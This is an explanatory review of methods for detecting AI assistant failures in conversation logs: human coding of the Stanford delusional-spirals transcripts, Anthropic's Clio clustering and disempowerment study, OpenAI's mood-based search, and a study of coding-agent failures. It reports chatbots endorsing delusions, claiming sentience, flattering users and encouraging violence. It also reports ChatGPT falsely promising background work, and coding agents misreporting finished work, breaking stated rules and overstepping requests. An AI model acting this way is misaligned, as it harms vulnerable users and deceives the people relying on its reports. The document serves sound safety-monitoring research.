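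Researchers don't agree on how high kappa should be. *Integrating Large Language Models into Qualitative Methods in Health Services Research* revised its codebook until kappa passed 0.95. *Tied together like a woven hat*, a study of sobriety among Alaska Natives, required 0.90 for its 25 broad categories but accepted 0.60 for 220 detailed ones, arguing that insisting on very high agreement can make exploratory research less valid. Coders can raise kappa by keeping only codes for things that are easy to spot. "The user mentions suicide" would score better than "the assistant isolates the user from friends", but the second may be the failure that nobody has tested for. A code with middling agreement can still point to a pattern that needs confirming, but it is a poor basis for estimating the percentage of conversations that contain the pattern.

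### How the Stanford team built and applied its codebook

Moore and colleagues' study is part of SPIRALS, the Stanford project that collects transcripts from people who report harm. It covers 19 users, 4,761 conversations and 391,562 messages. The researchers studied what they call delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a user's false beliefs develop, often with the chatbot's encouragement.

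The team recruited some participants through an online survey, which it ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with approval from its university's ethics board. The survey asked people to describe their experience and upload their logs, and every question was optional. Other participants came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support community for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. With these participants' consent, the project removed identifying details before the researchers saw the logs. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories.

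*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using the same logs, states that all participants gave informed consent. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so someone else must have consented in that case. Family members supplied some of the logs.

The researchers excluded logs in languages other than English, files they could not easily parse, and logs with no evidence of delusions. One person supplied 31% of the remaining messages and the five smallest logs together supplied less than 1%, so many of the study's percentages are averages across participants, in which each person counts equally. ChatGPT exports keep alternative versions of a conversation, created when a user edits a message or asks for another reply. The researchers kept only one version of each conversation, so some replies that users rejected are missing.

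Five researchers read all of the first three logs they obtained, as well as samples from every log. They discussed what they saw, consulted psychiatric questionnaires and diagnostic criteria, and drafted 53 codes. After three rounds of labelling and revision they had 28, covering sycophancy, delusional content, relationships, mental health and harm. They chose codes based on the behaviour's potential for harm and how often it appeared. Considering frequency makes the codebook more practical, but could exclude a failure that occurred only once or twice.

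Applying 28 codes by hand to so many messages was not feasible. At 20 seconds a message, one person would need about 2,200 hours just to read them all, which is more than a year of full-time work. The researchers instead gave the codebook to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model. For each code, the model read a message and the three before it, then scored the match from 0 to 10. Most codes counted as present at a score of 7 or more, but the researchers required at least 9 for the codes about harm and a few others, to reduce false alarms. So people defined the categories and the model applied them, whereas in automated clustering an algorithm also forms the groups.

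Three preceding messages are often too few to tell whether a user is writing fiction or stating a belief. One participant developed romantic feelings for a character while writing a screenplay with the chatbot. Another came to think, through discussions of science fiction, that they were a character with supernatural powers. If a model is given only a message from the middle of such a log and the three before it, the start of the story is missing. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the model separate role-play from sincere statements, but they still list confusion between the two as a source of error.

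To check the labels, they took 10 messages the model had flagged and 10 chosen at random for each code, 560 in all. Three of seven researchers labelled each message without seeing the model's answer. Agreement among the researchers, measured with a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.613, and agreement between the model and the human majority was 0.566. The model agreed with the majority nearly as well as the researchers agreed with one another, but neither figure is high. All seven researchers were co-authors who knew the codebook, and outsiders might have agreed less.

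Most of the model's errors were false positives. People rejected 116 of its 299 positive labels, and it missed only 8 of the 191 cases they found. Among the randomly chosen messages, which better represent the logs, people confirmed 19 of 49 positive labels. Accuracy varied widely between codes, so some results are much more reliable than others.

### What the researchers found

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained at least one of six markers of sycophancy. (The paper's introduction gives more than 80%, but a later summary by Moore and colleagues repeats the lower figure.) The chatbots praised or encouraged the user in 65% of their messages, attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%, and restated what the user had said in 36.3%. These behaviours are not always signs of misalignment, since a good counsellor also restates and encourages, and the codebook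 counts simple reassurance as encouragement.

Grand significance is a more worrying code because it covers telling someone that their ideas will change history. But in the validation sample, people confirmed only 4 of the 13 messages the model flagged for it. If that rate held across the logs, the true share would be about 12% rather than 37.5%. This casts doubt on the 37.5% figure, though 13 messages are too few to support a corrected one.

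The result on sentience is stronger. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were conscious or had feelings in 21.2% of their messages, and in all but one participant's logs. People confirmed 13 of the 14 flagged messages in the sample. Every participant treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages as it was across all the logs, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Because the baseline covers all the logs, these ratios partly reflect differences between people who had a romance with a chatbot and people who discussed physics with one.

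The paper says in one place that 19 users expressed romantic interest and in another that 15 did. Its table of codes lists 15 users with at least five such messages, so the 19 probably include users who sent fewer, and the model may have mislabelled some of those messages.

After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued for more than twice as many messages as they did after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, they continued for more than 50% longer. The calculation compares messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through a conversation, so a message with more messages after it must come from a longer conversation. The result therefore shows that romance and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations. It can't show whether they prolong a conversation or appear because the user is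 already deeply involved.

The researchers checked messages from users in crisis more carefully. Two of them read every user message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. They then counted how often each kind of response appeared at least once in the next three messages.

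| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The 33.3% figure is one of the study's weakest, though it has attracted attention. One passage of the paper gives 17% instead, while the later summary repeats 33.3%. More seriously, the researchers verified the users' messages but relied on the model's labels for the chatbots' responses. In the validation sample, people confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages that the model had flagged for facilitating violence. The model may be more accurate immediately after a violent message, where a real case is more likely. Its labels for replies that discouraged violence were just as unreliable, so chatbots may have discouraged violence even less often than the table suggests. The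 percentages also describe very few people, since only two users sent five or more violent messages and only three sent five or more suicidal ones.

None of this uncertainty applies to a reply that people have read, and a single harmful reply is enough to show that the failure exists. For example, one user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and told him that if he still wanted to "burn them", he should do it with her beside him.

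### What the study can and cannot support

The study is good evidence that these behaviours occurred in conversations with real users, often repeatedly, and its codebook gives other analysts specific behaviours to look for. Like other transcripts from people who report harm, these logs cannot show how common the problem is. The researchers also removed any logs without signs of delusion, which is why all 19 contained delusions.

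The study also had no comparison group. Researchers could recruit people who used the same models as heavily over the same months without being harmed, and code their logs with the same codebook. If the chatbots also praised those users in 65% of messages, praise alone could not explain why some people developed delusions. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell which of the 28 codes distinguish a harmful conversation from an ordinary long one.

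Moore and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say their sample was small and limited to people who were willing and able to report harm, and that such experiences may be rare. The logs often don't cover a user's whole history with chatbots, and the team had few diagnoses or records of what happened to people's mental health. They warn that false labels could substantially change the results. They also say their codes appear in harmless conversations, so nobody should use the codebook to classify a conversation as delusional. They recommend the automated version only for broad statistics or for choosing messages that people will then read.

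Some claims based on the study go further. *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), describes AI as amplifying users' distorted beliefs and "leading some people to take real-world, dangerous actions". The paper itself recommends that general-purpose chatbots not claim sentience or express romantic or platonic interest in users. There may be good reasons for that policy, such as not misleading people about what chatbots are, but the study does not show that it would prevent delusions.

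Mehta and colleagues studied the order of messages to get better evidence about cause. A chatbot's delusional statements helped predict the user's later ones, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. A model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots only echoed their users. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's own earlier messages on its later ones, so a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep doing so.

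This makes it less likely that the chatbots merely reflected beliefs that would have developed anyway, but it does not rule that out. Lack of sleep or a frightening event could affect what a user writes for days without appearing in the log. An experiment could test this directly, but Mehta and colleagues point out that exposing people to a delusional chatbot would be unethical. The labels are also imperfect, since human coders rejected about a third of the user messages that the language model had marked as delusional. The model also received the three previous messages as context, so a delusional message may have made it more likely to label the next one delusional, which could create some of the apparent influence.

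Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, later turned passages from these logs into a test for other models.

### What clinicians and users add

A psychiatrist helped refine the Stanford codebook, and clinical knowledge affects what coders notice. For example, the codebook distinguishes acknowledging the feelings behind a suicidal thought, which can help, from encouraging suicide. A coder without clinical training might count both as dangerous or both as kind.

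But clinicians can disagree badly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight qualities, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. Although the psychiatrists first practised together for 90 minutes, their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed on most.

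Interviews showed that each psychiatrist applied a different standard fairly consistently. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a cold but safe reply would drive people away. The third gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and so scored 92% of the replies at 2 out of 5. An average of these ratings would not represent any psychiatrist's clinical judgment.

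*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each conversation, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77. Many of the 30 items on their form were about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts, which is easier to agree on than how empathetic a reply is. The clinicians also saw whole conversations, whereas Jafari's psychiatrists saw single replies. But all six worked for Spring Health, the mental health company whose staff developed the rubric, and clinicians elsewhere might agree less. The comparison suggests that coders should use a codebook to record what the chatbot did, and that experts should discuss separately whether it was good practice, so that they can disagree openly.

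People from the group can identify things that neither clinicians nor engineers would think to code. Bentley and colleagues got feedback on their rubric from people who had experienced mental illness or suicidal thoughts. For the Stanford codebook, the researchers describe their own professional expertise but do not mention participants helping to write the codes.

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through such episodes. Moore and colleagues report that many of their own participants gave interviews for this work, and that these accounts supported the logs. Several people had started with practical tasks and drifted towards emotional support or grand theories. They described lost sleep, lost money and damaged relationships, much of which might never appear in a log. One said that the chatbot "plays on the thing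 that you strive most" for, meaning discovery, visibility and validation. A coder could add a code for flattery aimed at an ambition the user revealed earlier, but applying it would require reading far more than four messages. The interviews also led Yang and colleagues to call for clearer terms than "delusion" and "psychosis", which they consider too broad for such varied experiences. Coders whose codebook uses those words may miss people who would never apply them to themselves.

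### The cost to readers

Close reading also exposes people to distressing material. The Stanford logs include sexual trauma, threats to kill and a suicide. Bentley and colleagues gave their clinician raters access to mental health support, even though the raters had at least eight years' experience and the conversations were simulated. The ethics statement by Moore and colleagues mentions training in research with human subjects, but not support for the people who read the logs. Researchers reading real logs need at least as much support as clinicians reading simulated ones, especially if they are students who can't easily refuse the work.

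Using a language model to select messages would reduce the hours and the exposure. But the model would select only messages that fit the existing codes, so to find failures that have no code, someone would still have to read some of the conversations it did not flag.

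## Clustering conversations automatically

Automated clustering is another way to look for failures that have no code. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, an algorithm groups similar descriptions, and an analyst looks through the groups for anything unexpected. The best-documented tool for this is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) includes the tool's prompts, most of its settings and several tests of its accuracy.

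### How Clio works

The analyst starts with a sample of conversations, which may be random. Claude can screen the sample with a yes-or-no question, as it did before the 2024 US election to pick out conversations about politics. The same kind of screening could pick out conversations from a specific group of users.

Claude then extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its language or the user's request. For most facets, Claude answers a question in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. The standard question in 2024 was "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" A program computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.

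Next, a smaller model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists, so they can be treated as nearby points in space. Clio groups the points with an algorithm called k-means:

1. Choose a number of clusters, k, and place k centres among the points.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its points.
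4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

The aim is to minimise the sum of the squared distances between points and their centres. The result depends partly on where the centres start and may not be the best possible grouping.

Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. This protects privacy, but it can also remove the conversations that show a rare failure. The version that Anthropic's safety staff use keeps small clusters.

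To name a cluster, Claude reads 50 random summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it. Claude then writes a two-sentence description and a name of up to ten words that should distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.

A large dataset can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It groups similar clusters into batches of about 40, and Claude proposes broader categories for each batch, merges duplicates and assigns every cluster to a category. The process repeats until only a few categories remain. Each level is smaller than the one below it by the same ratio:

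ratio = (number of top categories / number of base clusters)^(1 / (levels − 1))

With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

Clustering loses much of the detail in a conversation. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of a WildChat user who asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. The conversation went into a cluster about developing language models, and at the top level into "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A reader can't tell from either name whether the answer worked.

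### How accurate it is

Anthropic's staff checked each step by hand. They compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. The staff also checked 5,904 assignments to 183 clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster clearly did not belong there. The cluster names fitted 99% of the clusters made from random conversations and 96% of those made from conversations that safety systems had flagged.

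A second test covered the whole process. Claude wrote 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them, then matched each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and scored above 92% in every language. It scored 84% on a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the artificial conversations.

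This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but searching for failures is harder. The researchers supplied the 20 correct topics for the last step, and the topics averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each. Neither test measured whether Clio could find a few dozen conversations in which the assistant made the same mistake. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

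Most of the problems Anthropic reports finding with Clio were misuse by users. For example, Anthropic's announcement of the tool, *Clio* (2024), describes a network of automated accounts that generated spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but together the accounts formed a cluster that staff could recognise as abuse.

Clio also revealed faults in Anthropic's own safety classifiers, the models that flag harmful conversations. Claude scored a random sample of conversations for how concerning they were, and the researchers looked for clusters where its scores and the classifiers' flags disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, probably because CVs contain so much personal information. They had also wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and missed sexually explicit text in translation requests. The CV case resembles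 the unanticipated failures that this kind of search is meant to find, because the mistake mainly affected one group.

### How a rare failure disappears into a topic

Suppose 2,000 users ask an assistant for help with spreadsheets, half with formulas and half with macros. In 40 of the macro conversations, the assistant's code deletes the user's data without warning.

An analyst first clusters the conversations by what the user asked. To keep the arithmetic simple, give each embedding two numbers instead of 768. Put the requests for formulas at (−1, 0) and the requests for macros at (1, 0). The 40 users who lost data also asked how to get it back, so their requests are slightly different and sit at (1, 1). With k = 2, the two obvious groupings are:

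| Grouping | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|
| Formulas in one cluster, all macros in the other | 38 |
| The 40 failures in one cluster, everything else in the other | 1,959 |

The first total is far smaller, so k-means groups the conversations by topic. The failures make up 4% of the macro cluster, so Claude would see about two of them among the 50 summaries it reads to name the cluster. It would probably choose a name like "Write Excel macros".

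A third cluster would separate the failures in this simple example, but real requests vary in many other ways. If half the macros were for payroll and half for sales, and this difference moved each macro 0.5 away from their shared centre, splitting them by purpose would reduce the total by 250. Separating the failures would reduce it by only 38. The analyst might need many more clusters before the failures got one of their own.

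Now suppose the analyst clusters the same conversations by what the assistant did wrong. It did nothing wrong in 1,900 of them, which are at (0, 0). The 60 with a formula that doesn't work are at (3, 0), and the 40 deletions are at (0, 3). With k = 3, k-means gives each group its own cluster. With k = 2, it separates the faulty formulas but groups the deletions with the 1,900 faultless conversations. The analyst can avoid this by removing the faultless conversations first. The deletions then make up 40% of the rest.

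The number of clusters, k, therefore matters as well as the facet. Anthropic increases k for larger datasets but keeps the values secret because they could reveal how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed. Its published cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, more than twice the size of the group of failures in this example.

Asking a model what went wrong can also fail because the model may not detect the fault. A macro that deletes data, for example, may look fine until the user comes back to complain. A leading question may prompt the model to report faults that aren't there. To reduce such errors, Anthropic's researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks.

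### The disempowerment study

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio's method in *Who's in Charge?* to study how Claude might undermine people's ability to think and decide for themselves. They analysed 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025.

They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A log rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They rated three types:

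- **Reality distortion:** Claude may give the user false beliefs or strengthen ones they already have, for example by confirming a delusion.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user relies on Claude for moral judgments, such as whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote.

Only some of this is misalignment. A severe rating for reality distortion means Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, which is clearly bad behaviour, but one for action distortion depends mainly on how much the user delegates. Someone who asks for a breakup message and is happy with it may have been well served.

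#### How the researchers rated conversations

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three types. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority. It then described the relevant behaviour, and the researchers clustered the descriptions.

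They tested the first step on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The small model wrongly removed 12% of the conversations that the full process rated moderate or severe on any scale, so the published rates are probably somewhat too low for that reason alone.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 English conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. Opus 4.5 gave the same label 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture rather than precise rates.

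#### How often it happened

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Type | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. Disempowerment potential was more common where the amplifying factors were stronger. The method may account for some of this correlation, since the same model made all the ratings from the same transcript, and an emotional conversation could raise several of them at once.

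The combined rate of moderate and severe ratings varied greatly by subject. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate, at about 8% in the paper's text and 9.5% in Anthropic's chart. Healthcare came next, along with society and culture, both at roughly 5% to 6%. The rate for software development was close to zero, which lowers the overall average because about 40% of all conversations involved software.

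#### What the clusters showed

The 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion formed 132 clusters, averaging about 55 conversations each. In one cluster, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy against the user. In another, it agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. Claude most often distorted reality by endorsing what the user believed, and rarely by inventing facts.

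The clusters for value judgments included conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. In the clusters for actions, Claude wrote romantic messages for users to send, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them. These details come from model-written summaries, whose quotations are illustrative, not exact. During development, the researchers found that some summaries did not match the conversations perfectly.

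They also looked for signs that users had been affected, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. The true rates could be higher, since many people would never return to tell Claude what happened. But the researchers had only a handful of confirmed cases to check these ratings against, so some detections may be wrong.

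Clustering can expose a faulty category. The authority scale was meant to identify users who submitted to Claude, but the second most common pattern it picked up was users making Claude submit to them and call them "Master". This mistake was obvious from the cluster descriptions, but a count of high ratings would have hidden it.

#### Why the rate rose

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied changes over a longer period using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

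Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about that time and are one possible cause, but the rate rose over several months instead of jumping when they were released. People also began to discuss personal subjects more often, but the rate rose within those subjects too, so this shift can't fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling. The mix of people who gave ratings may also have changed. If newer models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have rated conversations to complain about such mistakes, and personal conversations would have become a larger share of the sample.

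Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Giving the same user messages to older and newer models would hold the users constant and show whether the models had changed.

#### Why users' ratings don't reveal the problem

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of distortion. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Approval was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and the researchers found signs of harm, but regret was one of those signs, so low ratings are unsurprising. The paper also reports low approval for actual harm to value judgments, but that result is doubtful because the researchers could not find a clear example when they built the classifier for such harm.

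As with the GPT-4o update, a developer that relied on approval could reward the behaviour it should be trying to prevent. The researchers tested this risk using a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so training on those scores might leave the problem roughly as it was.

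### Clustering compared with human coding

None of these studies used both methods on the same logs to see which failures each missed, so the comparison must rely on less direct evidence.

For large datasets, clustering is far cheaper than reading conversations manually. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for extracting facets. The estimate assumes short conversations and leaves out staff time. A person who spent two minutes on each conversation would need more than 3,300 hours. Stronger models cost more, but Sharma and colleagues limited the expense by using one only on the 7% of conversations that passed the first screen.

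A person reading a single conversation can notice something that nobody asked about, while a clustering tool keeps only a short answer to a question somebody chose in advance. But the tool can reveal patterns across thousands of conversations, such as the spam network, that a person reading them one at a time would probably miss.

The two methods can also be combined. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) each read a sample of WildChat conversations and together defined eight types of failure that users don't openly complain about, such as the assistant confidently giving a wrong answer that the user accepts. Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled 100,000 conversations.

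Before this, the researchers compared Opus with GPT-5.4 on 10,000 conversations. When the two models assigned the eight types directly from the transcripts, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52. It rose to 0.81 when the researchers split the work into two steps. Models first tagged each conversation with any of 63 signals, such as a user expressing frustration, and then Opus and GPT-5.4 assigned the types using only a report of those signals. But both used the same reports, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels were right.

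The eighth type, a catch-all for failures with no recognisable signal, applied to just 10 conversations. Potts and Sudhof take this as a sign that they missed few kinds of failure, but it is weak evidence, because a failure that triggered none of the 63 signals would have left nothing in the report for the model to classify.

Neither human coding nor clustering is easy to reproduce. Human coders often disagree, as the Stanford team did. An analyst who saves the data and settings can repeat a clustering run, but outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's because the conversations are private and the number of clusters is secret. The clusters can also change with the algorithm's starting positions, so running the analysis several times would help show which ones are stable.

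People are better at following one user over a long period. Clio's summaries are weakest for long conversations with several topics. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone became more dependent on Claude over several months. A person can read a user's whole history, but can do this for only a few users.

Conversations from a small group of users are hard to cluster unless the analyst selects them first. Sharma and colleagues got clusters of about 55 conversations after removing most of the irrelevant ones from an initial 1.5 million. With only a few hundred conversations, it is usually simpler to read them all.

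These differences suggest different combinations for different jobs:

| Job | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Find unknown failures in millions of conversations | Cluster by what the assistant did wrong, then read samples from suspicious clusters |
| Find unknown failures in a small group | Select the group, read a few hundred conversations, then use what they reveal to write questions for clustering the rest |
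| Count a failure that is already defined | Have a model apply a codebook, and check its labels against human ones |
| Study harm that develops over months | Have people read complete histories, with a model to help find relevant passages |

Clustering can also help researchers write the codebook. Sharma and colleagues had a model summarise how conversations affected users' control over their own lives, then clustered the summaries to help them choose what to rate. Next, Claude invented borderline cases for a researcher to judge until the differences between mild, moderate and severe were clear enough to write down. Potts and Sudhof read conversations first, which was practical because WildChat is public. An analyst who isn't allowed to read the logs has to start with clusters.

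## Finding failures through users' reactions

Users often react to an assistant's mistakes by complaining, correcting it, repeating the request, getting upset or leaving. An analyst can search for these reactions without knowing what caused them, so the method suits failures that nobody has thought to test for. It works badly when users don't notice a failure, or when they enjoy it.

### How much a reaction reveals

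The clearest reaction is a thumbs-down, but few people give one. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks and about 6,300 conversations, the developers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in only 0.6% of turns. A language model found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of their messages, nearly all of it negative. Two people who labelled a sample agreed with the model on 85% of the negative messages and 69% of the positive ones.

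The model initially misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers had it separate the developer's own words from the error log and judge only the developer's words. A bigger problem, and a harder one to fix, was that about a third of the conversations contained only one user message, so there was no later message in which the developer could react.

Users may also be dissatisfied without showing it in what they write. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which the users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. They tested how well various methods could identify the user messages that came straight after such a reply, which made up about 18% of all user messages. On a scale where random guessing would score about 18%, the best methods scored 33%, and GPT-5.1 scored 26% when it read only the user's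 message. It did worse when it also saw the assistant's previous reply, partly because it mistook ordinary changes of topic for dissatisfaction. The dataset is small, but few studies have labels from the users themselves.

### OpenAI's search for unknown misalignments

Sheahan, a researcher at OpenAI, searched ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. The search covered only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it worked as follows:

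1. An AI judge finds conversations in which the user's mood deteriorates.
2. The judge considers whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might have caused the change.
3. If so, it explains what went wrong, quotes evidence from the conversation and describes the apparent effect on the user. It can also rate the severity from 0 (no misalignment) to 7.
4. Models cluster the diagnoses and summarise the common themes.

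The second step is necessary because people often become upset for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Someone who is grieving may sound sadder with every message, however well the assistant responds. But asking a judge what the assistant did wrong could encourage it to find a fault, and Sheahan does not report how often the judge wrongly faulted ChatGPT in ordinary traffic.

In one published example, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, though it could not work between messages. The user waited for hours before ChatGPT admitted this. In another, it asked the same follow-up question in eight consecutive turns instead of taking the obvious next step, though none of those replies would have looked bad alone.

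A third example was found partly by luck. A user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but it complied. The judge flagged the conversation because it took the pleas in the draft as signs of the user's own distress, although the possible victim was the message's intended recipient.

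#### What "twice as likely" means for a search

Sheahan found that conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. That makes them a better place to look than a random sample, but most violations could still be elsewhere. Suppose mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and violations occur in 4% of those and 2% of the rest. Only the ratio between the last two figures comes from the study. Among 100,000 conversations, 400 with worsening mood would contain violations, and so would 1,800 of the others. Searching only the conversations with worsening mood would therefore miss 82% of those containing violations.

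#### How well the judges did

As a check, Sheahan compared the judges' findings for three models with what OpenAI already knew about them. The judges found that GPT-5's faults were more often about tone than GPT-4o's, which matched complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. They also found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. This shows that the method detects real differences between models. It is weaker evidence that the method finds unfamiliar failures, because users had already complained publicly about some of these problems.

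Sheahan also tested the judges on a set of real conversations and deliberately provoked failures, all labelled by human experts. GPT-5 did better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, which did better than the still older o1. The stronger judges gave severity scores closer to the experts' and found more of the real problems without raising too many false alarms. Letting a judge reason for longer helped less than using a stronger model. The test set contained more misbehaviour than ordinary traffic does, so a larger share of flags would be wrong in real use.

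Sheahan expects detection to keep improving as models become more capable. But the assistants under review will improve too, and their mistakes may become harder to recognise. Potts and Sudhof note that in their own search of WildChat, the judges were much more capable than the models that had written the replies. A developer checking its newest model usually has no stronger model to use as a judge.

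Sheahan's post gives no absolute rates, either for the conversations the judges flagged or for any of the failures. It also doesn't break the results down by user group, so readers can't tell whether the method works well for developers but badly for people in crisis, whose mood may be falling anyway.

### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, applied the same idea to a single group, software developers. They collected 20,574 sessions with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands, from 1,639 public code repositories. Most of the sessions came from developers who had used a tool called SpecStory to publish their chat histories. The rest came from an early release of *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging.

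Tang and colleagues counted something as misalignment only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. GPT-5.4 read each session and flagged 29,896 such episodes, with quotations as evidence. The researchers found that many were wrong. In some, GPT-5.4 had flagged something the developer accepted. In others, it had flagged a task as not done when the agent might have done it outside the log. A second pass by GPT-5.4 removed the unsupported claims, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people checked a random 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

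Most coding benchmarks give an agent complete instructions, then run tests on the code it produces. They would catch some of the seven problems that developers objected to, but not the most common ones:

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Would tests on the finished code catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38% | Only if a test covers the rule |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Rarely, because the instructions leave less to guess |
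| Gave a false report of its work | 23% | No |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Usually |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 12% | Only if the code was wrong as a result |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | Only if the extra work broke something |
| Ran a faulty command | 3% | Only if it affected the code |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some episodes involved several problems. In one false report, the agent said that all ten parts of a task were complete and the feature worked. The developer tried it and immediately got an error, because the database lacked a column the feature needed. In another episode, a developer asked why one slide was in landscape. The agent treated the question as a request and changed the format, but the developer wanted every slide in landscape.

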